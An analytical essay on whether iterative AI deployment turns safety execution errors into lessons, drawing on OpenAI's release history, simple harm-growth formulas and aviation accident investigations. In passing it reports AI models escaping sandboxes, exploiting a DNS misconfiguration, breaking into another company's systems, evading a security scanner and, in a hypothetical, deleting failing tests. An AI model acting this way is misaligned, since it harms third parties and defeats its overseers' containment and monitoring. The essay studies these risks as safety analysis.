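# Whether iterative deployment turns AI safety mistakes into recoverable lessons

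## What iterative deployment and execution errors are

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing AI systems in steps and using what each step shows to make the next one safer. OpenAI has made it official policy, reasoning that real users and real tasks reveal faults that laboratory tests miss. Optimists about AI safety expect that when a company misapplies a sound safety method, the mistake will show up early, while it can do little harm, and the company will correct it before the next model, much as aviation learned from accidents and near misses. Pessimists reply that three things can break this process. The first is a capability jump, a gain between one model and the next large enough that old lessons may not hold. The second is opacity, when an error or its cause leaves no sign that developers can read. The third is the catastrophic tail, the rare outcomes so harmful that they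 outweigh all the ordinary ones or end the chance to learn.

### From training run to public release

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, starts as a very large set of numbers called parameters. In the first phase of training, a program adjusts these numbers until the model is good at predicting the next word in a huge body of text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was trained this way on 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). After this phase, a model can continue text fluently but doesn't consistently help users or refuse requests.

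Reinforcement learning (RL) shapes the model's habits. The model attempts a task, a program or second model called the grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much safety work happens at this stage. For example, a company that wants its model to refuse requests for malicious software has the grader give a low score to any answer that supplies it. But the model learns whatever the grader actually rewards, which may differ from what the staff intended.

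Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers call this text the chain of thought (CoT) and read it for signs of trouble, mostly with the help of other models. A model's monitorability is how well a reader can tell from its CoT what it is doing and why. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that cheats, which is more monitorable if it writes down its intention to cheat.

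Alongside this reading, developers run evaluations, which test for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour, both during training and before release. But a model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and its behaviour in the test is then a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. In research, staff train and test the model inside sandboxes, which are computing environments that restrict what it can reach. OpenAI now cuts frontier training off from the live internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out, to test the sandboxes. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work, often before any outsider has seen it. External deployment opens the model to other people and organisations, and OpenAI can limit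 access by starting with a small group of testers, capping usage, or reserving certain abilities for trusted users. Early on, when nobody can be sure how the model will behave, OpenAI relies on sandboxes and monitoring. Later it has to rely more on the model's own training.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the layers of monitoring OpenAI had in the autumn of 2026: probes that look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity, reviewer models that examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents that can read a full transcript and decide whether to call a human.

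### Execution errors, failed methods and unwanted aims

An execution error is a mistake in applying a safety method that would have worked if the staff had applied it as intended. Suppose a company wants to stop its coding assistant from cheating by writing code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers without solving the problem. It uses a grader that reads the finished code and gives every cheat a score of zero. An engineer types the wrong folder name, so the grader finds no code for a third of the tasks and gives them full marks by default. The assistant learns to cheat on those tasks. Once someone corrects the folder name and repeats the training, the method works.

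Even if the engineer typed everything correctly, training will reward subtle cheating if the grader is too weak to detect it. Checking the set-up won't reveal a slip, because nobody made one. The method itself has failed, so the company needs a different one.

A model that pursues unwanted aims is a separate category, because the phrase describes the trained model and leaves open how it got that way. For example, an assistant's behaviour might consistently serve to get its code accepted, whatever the user needs. It writes honest code wherever a grader might look, but once customers have the assistant, it deletes the tests that its code fails. Either a wrong folder name or a weak grader could have produced this assistant.

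A failure is an execution error, rather than a failure of the method, if the method would have worked when done properly. Often the only way to find out is to do it again properly. The words "as intended" also leave some room for interpretation. A method that works only if nobody on a large team ever makes a mistake is arguably a poor method, and a stubborn defender can defend almost any method by blaming the people who used it.

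Real incidents tend to combine execution errors with other problems. In September 2026, Business Today reported, an OpenAI model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and reached the live internet. The misconfiguration looks like a plain execution error, but it did no harm until the model exploited it, and nobody had asked the model to look for it. The incident also raises the question of whether sealing off a network is a sound method. Two months earlier, OpenAI agents had escaped a sandbox and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since written that the episode showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models, which is a judgement on the method as well as on its execution.

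### The learning loop

An error becomes a lesson through a five-step learning loop. The error surfaces by having a visible effect, someone recognises the effect as a problem, someone diagnoses the cause, the company corrects it, and the correction carries over to the next system. If any step fails, the lesson is lost. The folder-name error, for example, might surface in thousands of customers' programs and go unnoticed because the cheats resembled ordinary bugs. Or the staff might notice the cheating, conclude that the grader wasn't capable enough, and install a more capable one that looks in the same empty folder.

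*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one cycle of iterative deployment at OpenAI. The company gave a limited number of employees access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, then paused access when monitoring showed the model getting around restrictions meant to contain it. OpenAI traced the problem partly to evaluations that assumed shorter tasks and partly to its models' tendency to lose track of their instructions over long runs. It wrote new evaluations based on the failures, trained the model to retain instructions, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, because each action could look acceptable alone. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier episodes, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and staff judged those they missed to be minor. OpenAI then restored limited access.

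By OpenAI's account, four of the steps happened, though it acknowledged in a footnote that its replay could not guarantee that the model would attempt the same misdeeds again. The fifth step was still a promise that the experience would shape future releases.

How far iterative deployment can correct errors depends on the harm those errors can do. An error is recoverable if people can stop its harm and fix its cause before it does lasting large-scale damage. Stakes are low when the worst plausible result of an error is small and limited in reach. Recoverability and low stakes often go together, but an error can be recoverable even when stakes are high. If a model helps run a power grid, the worst plausible result is very bad, but a particular mistake may still be recoverable if an operator can cut the model off in time.

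The form of release also matters, because a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers but can't recall the weights (the trained parameters) once it has published them. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi separates closed from open iterative deployment for roughly this reason, and thinks a developer can responsibly be far more aggressive with the closed kind because it has better options if something goes wrong. Pessimists worry most about the first critical try, the first time anyone runs a system that could cause an unrecoverable disaster. That system has to be safe on that occasion, whatever developers learned from earlier ones.

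### How OpenAI came to the idea

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld it, saying people might misuse it to fabricate news, impersonate others, and automate spam and phishing. The company published a much smaller version, called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. In May it adopted the term "staged release", which it defined as "the gradual release of a family of models over time", with a pause after each stage to evaluate the effects. It released a medium version that month, a large one with 774 million parameters in August, and the full model in November. Selected research partners could study the bigger versions before the public had them.

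The partners' findings informed OpenAI's release decisions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the medium model scored 6.07, the large one 6.72 and the full one 6.91. OpenAI took the small increase from the large model to the full one as a reason to release the full model. More worryingly, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that further training could make GPT-2 generate extremist propaganda. By November, however, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse, and it presented the staged release as a test case for developers of more powerful models.

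The staged release of GPT-2 was a weak test of whether caution prevents harm. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the independent researcher Conor Leahy also announced that he had replicated it and planned to publish the result. Other developers had released larger models by the time the full GPT-2 came out. The staged release delayed the full model by some months and allowed some research, but nobody can tell from this episode what would have happened without it.

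In June 2020 OpenAI changed how it released models. It offered GPT-3, its next model, through an interface that let outside developers send requests to OpenAI, which could limit their use and detect abuse. Nearly two years later it published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), with Miles Brundage, then on its policy staff, as first author. By then its approach had most of the parts of iterative deployment: private trials with a few users, pilots of risky applications, caps on use, and reviews after incidents.

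OpenAI had prepared mainly for influence operations, which are organised campaigns of political disinformation. It caught and stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3, but many were doing other things, such as producing spam for dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of the model's output because it feared long misleading articles, and a pilot study showed that the caps had little effect on policy violations. In that case, the method failed even though it was applied correctly. OpenAI also admitted something closer to an execution error. Because staff had first regarded GPT-3 as an internal research artifact, they filtered toxic text from its training data less aggressively than they might have. They put more work into the filtering for later models.

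In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* extended the justification to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argued that deploying weaker systems was the way to avoid having only "one shot to get it right", and that it would let people work out what they wanted while the stakes were relatively low. The company said it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment shifted.

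The fullest statement came in early 2025 in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*. OpenAI wrote that it had once pictured AGI as a sudden moment but now saw it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It argued that if progress came in a leap, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with more caution than their power seemed to warrant, as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. If progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". But OpenAI also called lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones, and allowed that it might restrict some future systems to trusted users or constrained settings. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, summarized the approach on stage that April, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman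 on the future of AI*. He said the company learns to build safe systems by deploying them and getting feedback while the stakes are still relatively low.

### The quarrel over GPT-2

Brundage, who had been closely involved in the GPT-2 decision and had since left OpenAI, objected to the company's account of it. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reports that he praised most of the statement but called the GPT-2 release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He said none of the caution depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He worried that if OpenAI attributes its 2019 caution to mistaken theories, the next person with a concern will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to get a release delayed.

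The record from 2019 mostly supports Brundage. In its February announcement, OpenAI gave misuse as its reason for withholding GPT-2 and did not mention a sudden arrival of AGI. In its paper on the release, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model*, OpenAI explained that staggering the versions left time for risk analysis and let findings from smaller models guide decisions about larger ones. This is nearly the same as its 2025 account of iterative deployment. Still, OpenAI's version has some basis. MIT Technology Review reported that the company moved from withholding the model to releasing it in stages in May 2019, so the incremental plan Brundage describes took shape about three months after the first refusal. OpenAI had also defended that refusal in February partly as practice, because the field would eventually need norms for what to publish.

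thezvi defends the caution differently. Nobody in 2019 knew what the full model would do in the world, and the answer turned out to be nothing much, but he thinks the point of going in steps is to find that out while one can still turn back. He accepts iterative deployment on those terms, and only if developers use it in part to work out when to stop.

In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was pacing its work, which included pausing internal training and holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Twelve days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman argued for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

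## The argument that early errors become lessons

OpenAI's defence of building in steps rests on an argument that its documents give in pieces. Put in order and applied to execution errors, the argument has five premises:

1. Execution errors appear first while the stakes are low.
2. Someone notices them.
3. The developer works out the cause and fixes it.
4. The fix also holds for the next model.
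5. No error does unrecoverable damage before the developer has learned to prevent it.

If all five are true, the mistakes a developer makes today help make its later, more dangerous models safer. If any one of them is false for some errors, the argument fails for those errors. A developer could fix every error it noticed and still fail because of one it missed.

### What OpenAI states and what it assumes

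OpenAI makes the low-stakes argument most explicitly. Altman spoke of getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low in a TED interview, according to a transcript published by The Singju Post. Chris Anderson, the head of TED, had asked why people were leaving OpenAI's safety team, and Altman pointed to the safety record of systems that he said about 10% of the world used. Anderson replied that a track record wasn't the issue when the technology's power was growing exponentially, and asked whether OpenAI could shut things down quickly if it saw a danger. Altman agreed that this was important and that the stakes rise, but he went back to learning from deployment, which addresses early errors rather than the late one Anderson was asking about.

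OpenAI's main argument about noticing errors is that deployment reveals things that testing misses. It wrote in July 2026 that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, so it also needs close monitoring and the ability to roll a model back. That is a good reason to monitor models in use, but it doesn't show that every error produces signs that monitors could notice. In one episode, the long-running model reasoned explicitly about evading a security scanner, which presumably made the evasion easy to recognise.

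The premise about causes and fixes is mostly stated as a promise. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called iterative deployment one of the most important things OpenAI had figured out and wrote that the company "will learn quickly and course-correct". He also expected AI's emergent behaviours to become increasingly difficult to predict. He takes this as a reason to deploy in steps, but it is also a reason to expect that developers will find causes harder to trace. OpenAI does state that lessons carry over to the next model, but calls them useful and not definitive.

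OpenAI doesn't claim that every error will be recoverable, and it doesn't rely only on learning from errors. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets rules for dangerous capabilities, it won't release a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Altman wrote that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that developers and governments may at times have to solve serious problems together before going further.

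OpenAI's official position is more cautious than the simple argument that early errors become lessons. The company expects to learn from the errors it can survive, and it uses capability thresholds to guard against the rest. This approach depends heavily on the tests used to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and staff can make mistakes in a test as easily as in a grader.

### Why the argument is stronger for execution errors

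Staff can correct an execution error, such as the mistyped folder name, by following the right procedure, which already exists. If their grader is too weak, they have to invent a better one, and they may not be able to tell whether they have succeeded.

OpenAI's 2026 incidents differed in how hard they were to fix. In September, a model in training got through a DNS misconfiguration, and Business Today reported that monitoring flagged the breach within minutes. Network engineers already know how to configure DNS. The incident with the long-running model was harder to fix because running the old action-by-action checks more carefully would not have helped, so OpenAI had to build a new kind of monitor.

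*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* gives a rough estimate of how much learning from early errors might help. It replies to a 2022 essay in which the alignment researcher John Wentworth listed reasons why trial and error might fail for AI. The post considers whether careful staff could improve, step by step, an AI that is about as capable as a large team of very clever people, mostly under control and fairly willing to accept correction. It sorts Wentworth's reasons into three groups and guesses the chance that each one ruins the project: 25% for sudden capability jumps, 50% for deception and hidden problems, and 70% for confusion about what to aim for or how to measure it. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%.

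An execution error by definition involves a method that works, so it mostly avoids confusion. With confusion left out, the same guesses give about 38%. The post's author called the figures thinking out loud, and they deserve no more trust than that. But confusion is the largest of the three dangers, so execution errors avoid most of the largest one.

Knowing the right procedure helps engineers diagnose and repair an error, but it doesn't make the error visible or harmless. It also helps less with the next model than one might expect. Correcting the folder name fixes one mistake, but the next training run will have new folders and perhaps new engineers. A check that halts training whenever the grader finds nothing to grade would carry over to later runs, but somebody has to think of adding it.

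### The drug-testing objection

Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher at the Florida Institute of Technology, thinks the public would never accept this argument from a drug company. In *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (The Hill, 2023), he imagines a firm called XPharma announcing that it will deal with its drug's known safety problems by "gradual iterative deployment", so that people can get a feel for the drug as it improves. Mizrahi argues that releasing a faulty product repeatedly does not fix it, and that the people who take it have not agreed to be test subjects. He would put the burden of proof on AI companies and make them test their products on informed volunteers, in controlled conditions, before general release.

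Mizrahi is right that release alone fixes nothing, which is why the argument also needs the premises that errors will be noticed and repaired. But drug testing also proceeds in steps. He describes several phases of trials before approval and a fourth afterwards that looks for long-term effects in a larger population. Drug regulators therefore accept that some harms show up only in wide use, but they don't let the company decide for itself when to move to the next phase.

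The best reply to Mizrahi builds that restriction into AI policy. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator either permit a release or require a beta test on a limited number of users. The regulator then uses the test results to permit wider release or order the system withdrawn. In their economic model, this achieves the best outcome for society even though the regulator can't observe how risky the developer believes its system is. They assume that developers are more optimistic than everyone else, and show that taxing the harm generally fails when those beliefs are hidden.

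In this model, a small test can be very informative. The chance of getting an answer is (m/k)^a, where m is the number of testers, k is the number that would guarantee an answer, and a is below 1. If a is 0.25, testing 1% of k gives an answer about 32% of the time. But k may be very large, and for harms such as political polarisation, which Guerreiro and colleagues count among the risks, it could be most of the population. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example of limited testing, and say many people found the idea implausible when they first presented it.

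The reply also depends on people learning things from real use that they can't learn in a laboratory. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that learns about a technology's risks over time, whether or not anyone uses it, and find that the society should adopt it gradually. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that harms surface only through use, and more reliably as more people use the system. Under that assumption, he finds that faster adoption is generally better if society can reverse it.

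In Gans's model, whether society should adopt an AI system can depend on whether society can later withdraw it. Take an invented example in which a system brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and society values the second period at 0.9 of the first. There is a 45% chance that the system is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3 in each period. Full adoption has an expected loss of 0.35 in the first period but reveals whether the system is harmful. If society can then withdraw a harmful system and keep a harmless one, the second period has an expected value of 0.495 after discounting, so adoption is worthwhile overall. If society can't withdraw the system, the expected loss repeats and the best choice is not to adopt it at all.

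In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) makes the practical case for small experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit the damage. He writes about job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, and largely sets catastrophes aside.

Part of Mizrahi's objection still holds. A drug trial mostly endangers its volunteers, whereas an AI system can harm people who never used it, and neither the developer nor the user can consent for them. Hugging Face, for example, had not consented to the risk when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

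### An illustration with assumed numbers

Expected harm from live errors falls over time only if developers correct enough of them to offset the growing harm of the rest. Let c be the share of live errors that a developer corrects in each generation of models, and let g be the factor by which the harm of an uncorrected error grows from one generation to the next. A live error has a chance of 1 − c of surviving into the next generation, where it does g times as much harm, so its expected harm changes by a factor of (1 − c)g each generation. Expected harm shrinks only if that factor is below 1, which means that c must exceed 1 − 1/g.

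With values assumed for illustration, if c is 0.6 and g is 2, expected harm falls by a fifth each generation, to about 0.33 of its original size after five generations. If g is 4 instead, expected harm grows about tenfold over the same period.

| Growth in harm per generation (g) | Share of errors the developer must correct (c) | Expected harm after five generations if c = 0.6 (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
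| 1.5 | more than 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 2 | more than 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 4 | more than 0.75 | 10.5 |
| 10 | more than 0.90 | 1,024 |

In every row, the chance that an error survives all five generations is the same, about 1%. When g is 4, an error that survives does 1,024 times its original harm, which is enough to make the average ten times worse. A developer in this position could truthfully report that it had corrected 99 of every 100 errors, which illustrates Anderson's complaint about track records.

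The value of c can be about 0.6 even if each step of the learning loop usually succeeds. If each of the five steps succeeds nine times out of ten, independently of the others, then c is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

The formula also shows the advantage of iterative deployment. Suppose a developer corrects 60% of live errors after each step. A single fourfold jump would multiply expected harm by 1.6, while two doublings would multiply it by 0.8 twice, or 0.64 overall. Smaller steps therefore turn growth in expected harm into decline, provided that the developer completes a full round of learning at each one. If it rushes and corrects only 37% of errors after each doubling, expected harm ends up roughly where the single jump would have left it.

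### Where the pessimists' objections enter

Capability jumps raise g. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. If a training mistake left such a model prone to helping attackers, it could cause many times the harm that the same mistake would have caused in a weaker model. In a related result, Acemoglu and Lensman find that if damage is proportional to the productivity gains from a technology, a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly. A jump can also lower c, because fixes that worked on the old model may stop working on the new one.

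Opacity lowers c because people can't correct an error that leaves no sign. For such an error, c is zero and the harm grows by the full factor g each generation. If g is 2, the error does 32 times as much harm after five generations. Evaluation awareness can also lower c by hiding an error until release.

The formula assumes that people can always correct one generation's errors in the next. That assumption fails if an early error kills the people who would have learned from it or leaves them unable to act, even if c is 0.9. A falling average does not protect against this, because the disaster can come in the first generation.

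### What the formula leaves out

The formula's largest omission is new errors. It follows one error through time, but staff can make new mistakes with each model. Suppose c is 0.6 and g is 2, and each generation adds one new error as harmful as the old ones remaining in that model. The number of errors in each model settles at about 1.7, and total harm doubles every generation, even though the expected harm from any particular error falls by a fifth. To reduce the total, the developer would also have to cut the rate of new errors by more than half each generation. Fixing individual errors won't do that, so the optimist needs more general lessons, like the check for an empty folder.

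The formula also uses the same c for every error and every round. Developers probably fix the easy errors first. Errors that remain after three generations have already gotten through three rounds of checking, so the fourth round may well catch fewer than 60% of them.

Correlated errors are more likely to survive together. Suppose a model has ten errors and each has a 60% chance of correction. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten survive a generation is about 1 in 10,000. If they all fall in the same blind spot of one monitor, it is 40%. The formula gives the same expected harm in both cases, but a developer can cope with a few surviving errors much more easily than with ten at once.

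Harm may also grow unevenly. A flaw in a model's refusals may cause almost no harm for several generations, because the model doesn't know enough to help anyone build a weapon, then become very dangerous once a later generation does. A developer that estimated g from the early generations would get a number close to 1 and conclude that it was learning more than fast enough.

The formula also leaves out time, since it counts generations and ignores how long they last. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, which comes from scaling a technology up, from learning by waiting, which comes as time passes. Some side effects appear only after a system has run at large scale for long enough, so a developer that ships quickly may start the next generation before the errors of the last one have appeared. Koh and Sanguanmoo also allow for harms that are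 harder to mitigate at larger scale, in which case c would fall as deployment grows.

In one model, nobody can undo a scale-up, and the firm may not bear the full cost of the harm it does. The policy with the best worst-case result is a cap on how far the firm may scale in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The cap works even if the firm knows more than the regulator about the dangers, but only if the regulator can see how far the firm has scaled and enforce the cap without exception.

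## How aviation learned from accidents and near misses

Commercial aviation is strong evidence that an industry can learn from its errors and become lastingly safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT found that airlines worldwide had one passenger death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977, one per 7.9 million in 2008–2017, and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to ScienceAlert's *Study ranks air safety records and there's some good news*. MIT News' *Study flying keeps getting safer* reported that passengers in the latest period were about 39 times safer than those in the first. The risk has roughly halved every decade.

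US airlines improved even faster. In the late 1990s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, set a goal of cutting the fatality rate to 80% below its 1994–96 level by 2007. Barnett (2019) calculated that a passenger's risk of dying fell from 1 in 2.9 million flights in 1994–96 to 1 in 56.1 million in 2007–15, a drop of 95%.

These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from learning, because engines, navigation and weather forecasting also got better. Barnett's comparison between countries gives some indication. In 2008–15 the risk per boarding was 1 in 20 million in rich countries, 1 in 7 million in advancing ones and 1 in 1 million in the least developed. Airlines in all three groups buy many of the same aircraft, so much of the gap probably comes from how airlines operate and how regulators supervise them, though older planes and poorer airports must explain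 some of it.

### How the loop works

Airliners carry recorders that can survive a crash. They store cockpit sound and measurements such as altitude, speed and control positions, so investigators can reconstruct an error even when everyone who made it has died. Many airlines also collect data from ordinary flights and search it for signs of trouble, such as collision alarms.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and the FAA writes the rules. The NTSB publishes a finding of probable cause, sends recommendations to whoever can act on them, and grades the replies, but it can't change a rule itself. Because it didn't approve the aircraft or design the airspace, it has no earlier decisions of its own to defend.

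The weakness of this arrangement is that the FAA can reject the NTSB's recommendations. After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to require sightseeing flights in busy areas to carry equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and warns the crew of nearby traffic. In November 2024 the FAA replied that its current requirements were adequate.

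Accidents are too rare to reveal every hazard, so the FAA also collects reports of errors that did no harm. In 1976 it set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) with NASA. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants can report unsafe events, including their own mistakes. NASA runs the system to keep their identities confidential, and federal rules bar the FAA from using the reports in enforcement. Experts screen each report and issue an alert if the danger is urgent. Analysts then merge reports of the same event, remove identifying details and add the result to a public database.

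Airlines and air traffic controllers have similar schemes. Between February 2020 and October 2024, pilots filed 16,116 reports under the airline scheme connected with a single airport, Reagan National in Washington. With that many reports, someone has to judge which small deviations matter. An LSE review of Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls* highlights this skill and the rules that let people report errors in an industry sensitive to misconduct.

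A hazard may cause only one or two incidents at any one airline, so the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS) pools flight data and reports from many operators. MITRE, a research contractor, removes identifying details before it analyses the data and shares the results. ASIAS had 42 participants in 2012 and more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines.

Government and industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in the late 1990s. Its members, who include the FAA, manufacturers, airlines and pilots' unions, study past accidents, estimate how much risk each possible remedy would remove, and agree on which to adopt. Airlines adopt most of these remedies voluntarily, so they can change their training or install a warning system without waiting for a federal rule. CAST took on the 80% goal, and the industry beat it, though nobody can separate CAST's share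 of the gain from the effects of other changes in those years.

The FAA can order owners to modify an aircraft or ground every aircraft of that type. Grounding stops the harm before anyone understands its cause. In 2013 the FAA grounded Boeing's 787 after two battery fires, although nobody had died. The NTSB did not finish its investigation until late 2014.

### From wreckage to a changed chart

On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reconstructs the minutes before the collision.

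The jet was approaching runway 1 when the controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead, which meant circling over the river. The helicopter was flying down the river on Route 4, a helicopter path on an FAA chart. The controller told the helicopter crew about the jet when it was 6.5 nautical miles away and was one of several sets of lights in the dark. The instructor pilot answered that they had it in sight and asked for visual separation, under which a pilot takes responsibility for seeing and avoiding the other aircraft. The controller, who was handling helicopters and airplanes at once, agreed. Twenty seconds before the two aircraft collided, he told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet, but one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds while he was speaking and blocked that part of the message.

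The helicopter was also above Route 4's 200-foot ceiling when the aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The NTSB found that the Army had not made sure its pilots knew how far off their altimeters could be while still within tolerance.

Although flying above the ceiling looks like an execution error, the route was dangerous even for crews who followed it correctly, so better training alone would not have made it safe. Investigators worked out that, if everyone had kept to the chart, a helicopter at 200 feet over the east bank would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent to runway 33. The gap shrank if the helicopter drifted towards the middle of the river, and the chart set no limit on how far it could drift. Most of the Army pilots whom investigators interviewed wrongly believed that staying under the ceiling kept them clear of airliners.

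The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the crash. On March 11, 41 days after the crash, the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations: close the dangerous stretch of Route 4 whenever airplanes were landing on runway 33 or taking off in the opposite direction, and find helicopters another path. Three days later the FAA deleted that stretch from the chart and barred airplanes from the runway during certain helicopter operations, which the NTSB noted was more than it had requested. By January 2026 the FAA reported that it had removed Routes 4 and 6 entirely and adjusted others to keep helicopters clear of traffic at Dulles and Baltimore.

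Extending the lesson to other airports took longer. The FAA analysed helicopter routes around the country and found further hazards, but its analysis left out Reagan National. The NTSB's final report, published a year after the crash, made 50 recommendations to the FAA, the Army and other bodies. Many still depend on those bodies to act.

Route 4 came out of an earlier near miss. In the 1980s, controllers at the same airport cleared a Boeing 727 and a helicopter to take off at about the same time. The 727's captain braked hard and stopped on the grass about 130 feet from the river, and nobody was hurt. The NTSB recommended a chart of helicopter routes, and the FAA published one in 1986. The routes changed little over the next four decades, while traffic grew. FAA rules required a review of the chart every year, but the agency could not show the NTSB that it had done any.

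### What the records held before the collision

Several databases contained evidence of the danger before the January 2025 midair collision near Reagan National. From October 2021 to December 2024, the airport had 944,179 commercial takeoffs and landings, and on 15,214 of them an airplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 they came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Many of these encounters were legal, because pilots using visual separation may fly closer together than radar rules allow. But another radar database held 348 cases since 2018 in which helicopters on Routes 1 or 4 came within 500 feet of an arriving or departing airplane. It also showed that, over 13 months, about half the 523 flights on the northern part of Route 4 flew above the route's maximum altitude at some point. The FAA had not used the database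 to look for either problem.

Controllers at the airport had noticed the danger. In 2013, after a regional jet and a military helicopter nearly collided, they formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 east, away from the approach to runway 33. Former members told the NTSB that they knew of no formal reply, and one recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government. The group later proposed marking three danger spots on the chart, including the place where the collision eventually happened. The FAA's charting office refused because its specification used "hotspots" only for ground movements.

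The FAA's monitoring missed the problem partly because ASIAS relied heavily on records of collision-avoidance instructions, which tell airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The onboard system doesn't give these instructions below about 900 feet, because manoeuvring near the ground is dangerous, so it left no such records for the part of the descent where jets crossed Route 4. Milder warnings continue at lower heights, but about half the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record them.

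Reagan National looked ordinary in the records that did exist. Its rate of climb-or-descend instructions was 13.9 per 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7, and it ranked 114th of 257 airports. An automated tool that scans radar data for risky encounters produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The NTSB found that the reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, so a dangerous but legal encounter could pass review.

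About four in five helicopter flights on these routes near the airport were military, but the Army did not belong to ASIAS, and its own near-miss database contained no events near the airport. Helicopter operators mostly didn't know how often their flights set off alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out.

The pattern of close encounters looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports that early estimates of these encounters conflicted, so the NTSB formed a group to sort out the data. The FAA had no standard definition of "too close", and the NTSB has asked it to write one and publish a database of such encounters.

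But hindsight doesn't excuse the response to the controllers, who had identified the right place and suggested a workable fix more than a decade earlier. The error surfaced often, and people close to it noticed and diagnosed it. The learning loop failed at correction, because those people could only make proposals and nobody with authority had to respond.

### The 737 MAX between two crashes

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, so software called MCAS pushed it down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

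The FAA acted quickly at first, issuing an emergency directive on November 7 that reminded pilots how to counter this kind of failure, and Boeing began redesigning the software. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that on December 3 FAA staff estimated the risk of flying without the redesign. They projected more than 15 further crashes and over 2,900 deaths across the 30-year life of a 4,800-aircraft fleet, even with the directive in force. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the fleet keep flying, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft. The FAA grounded the fleet only after a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people.

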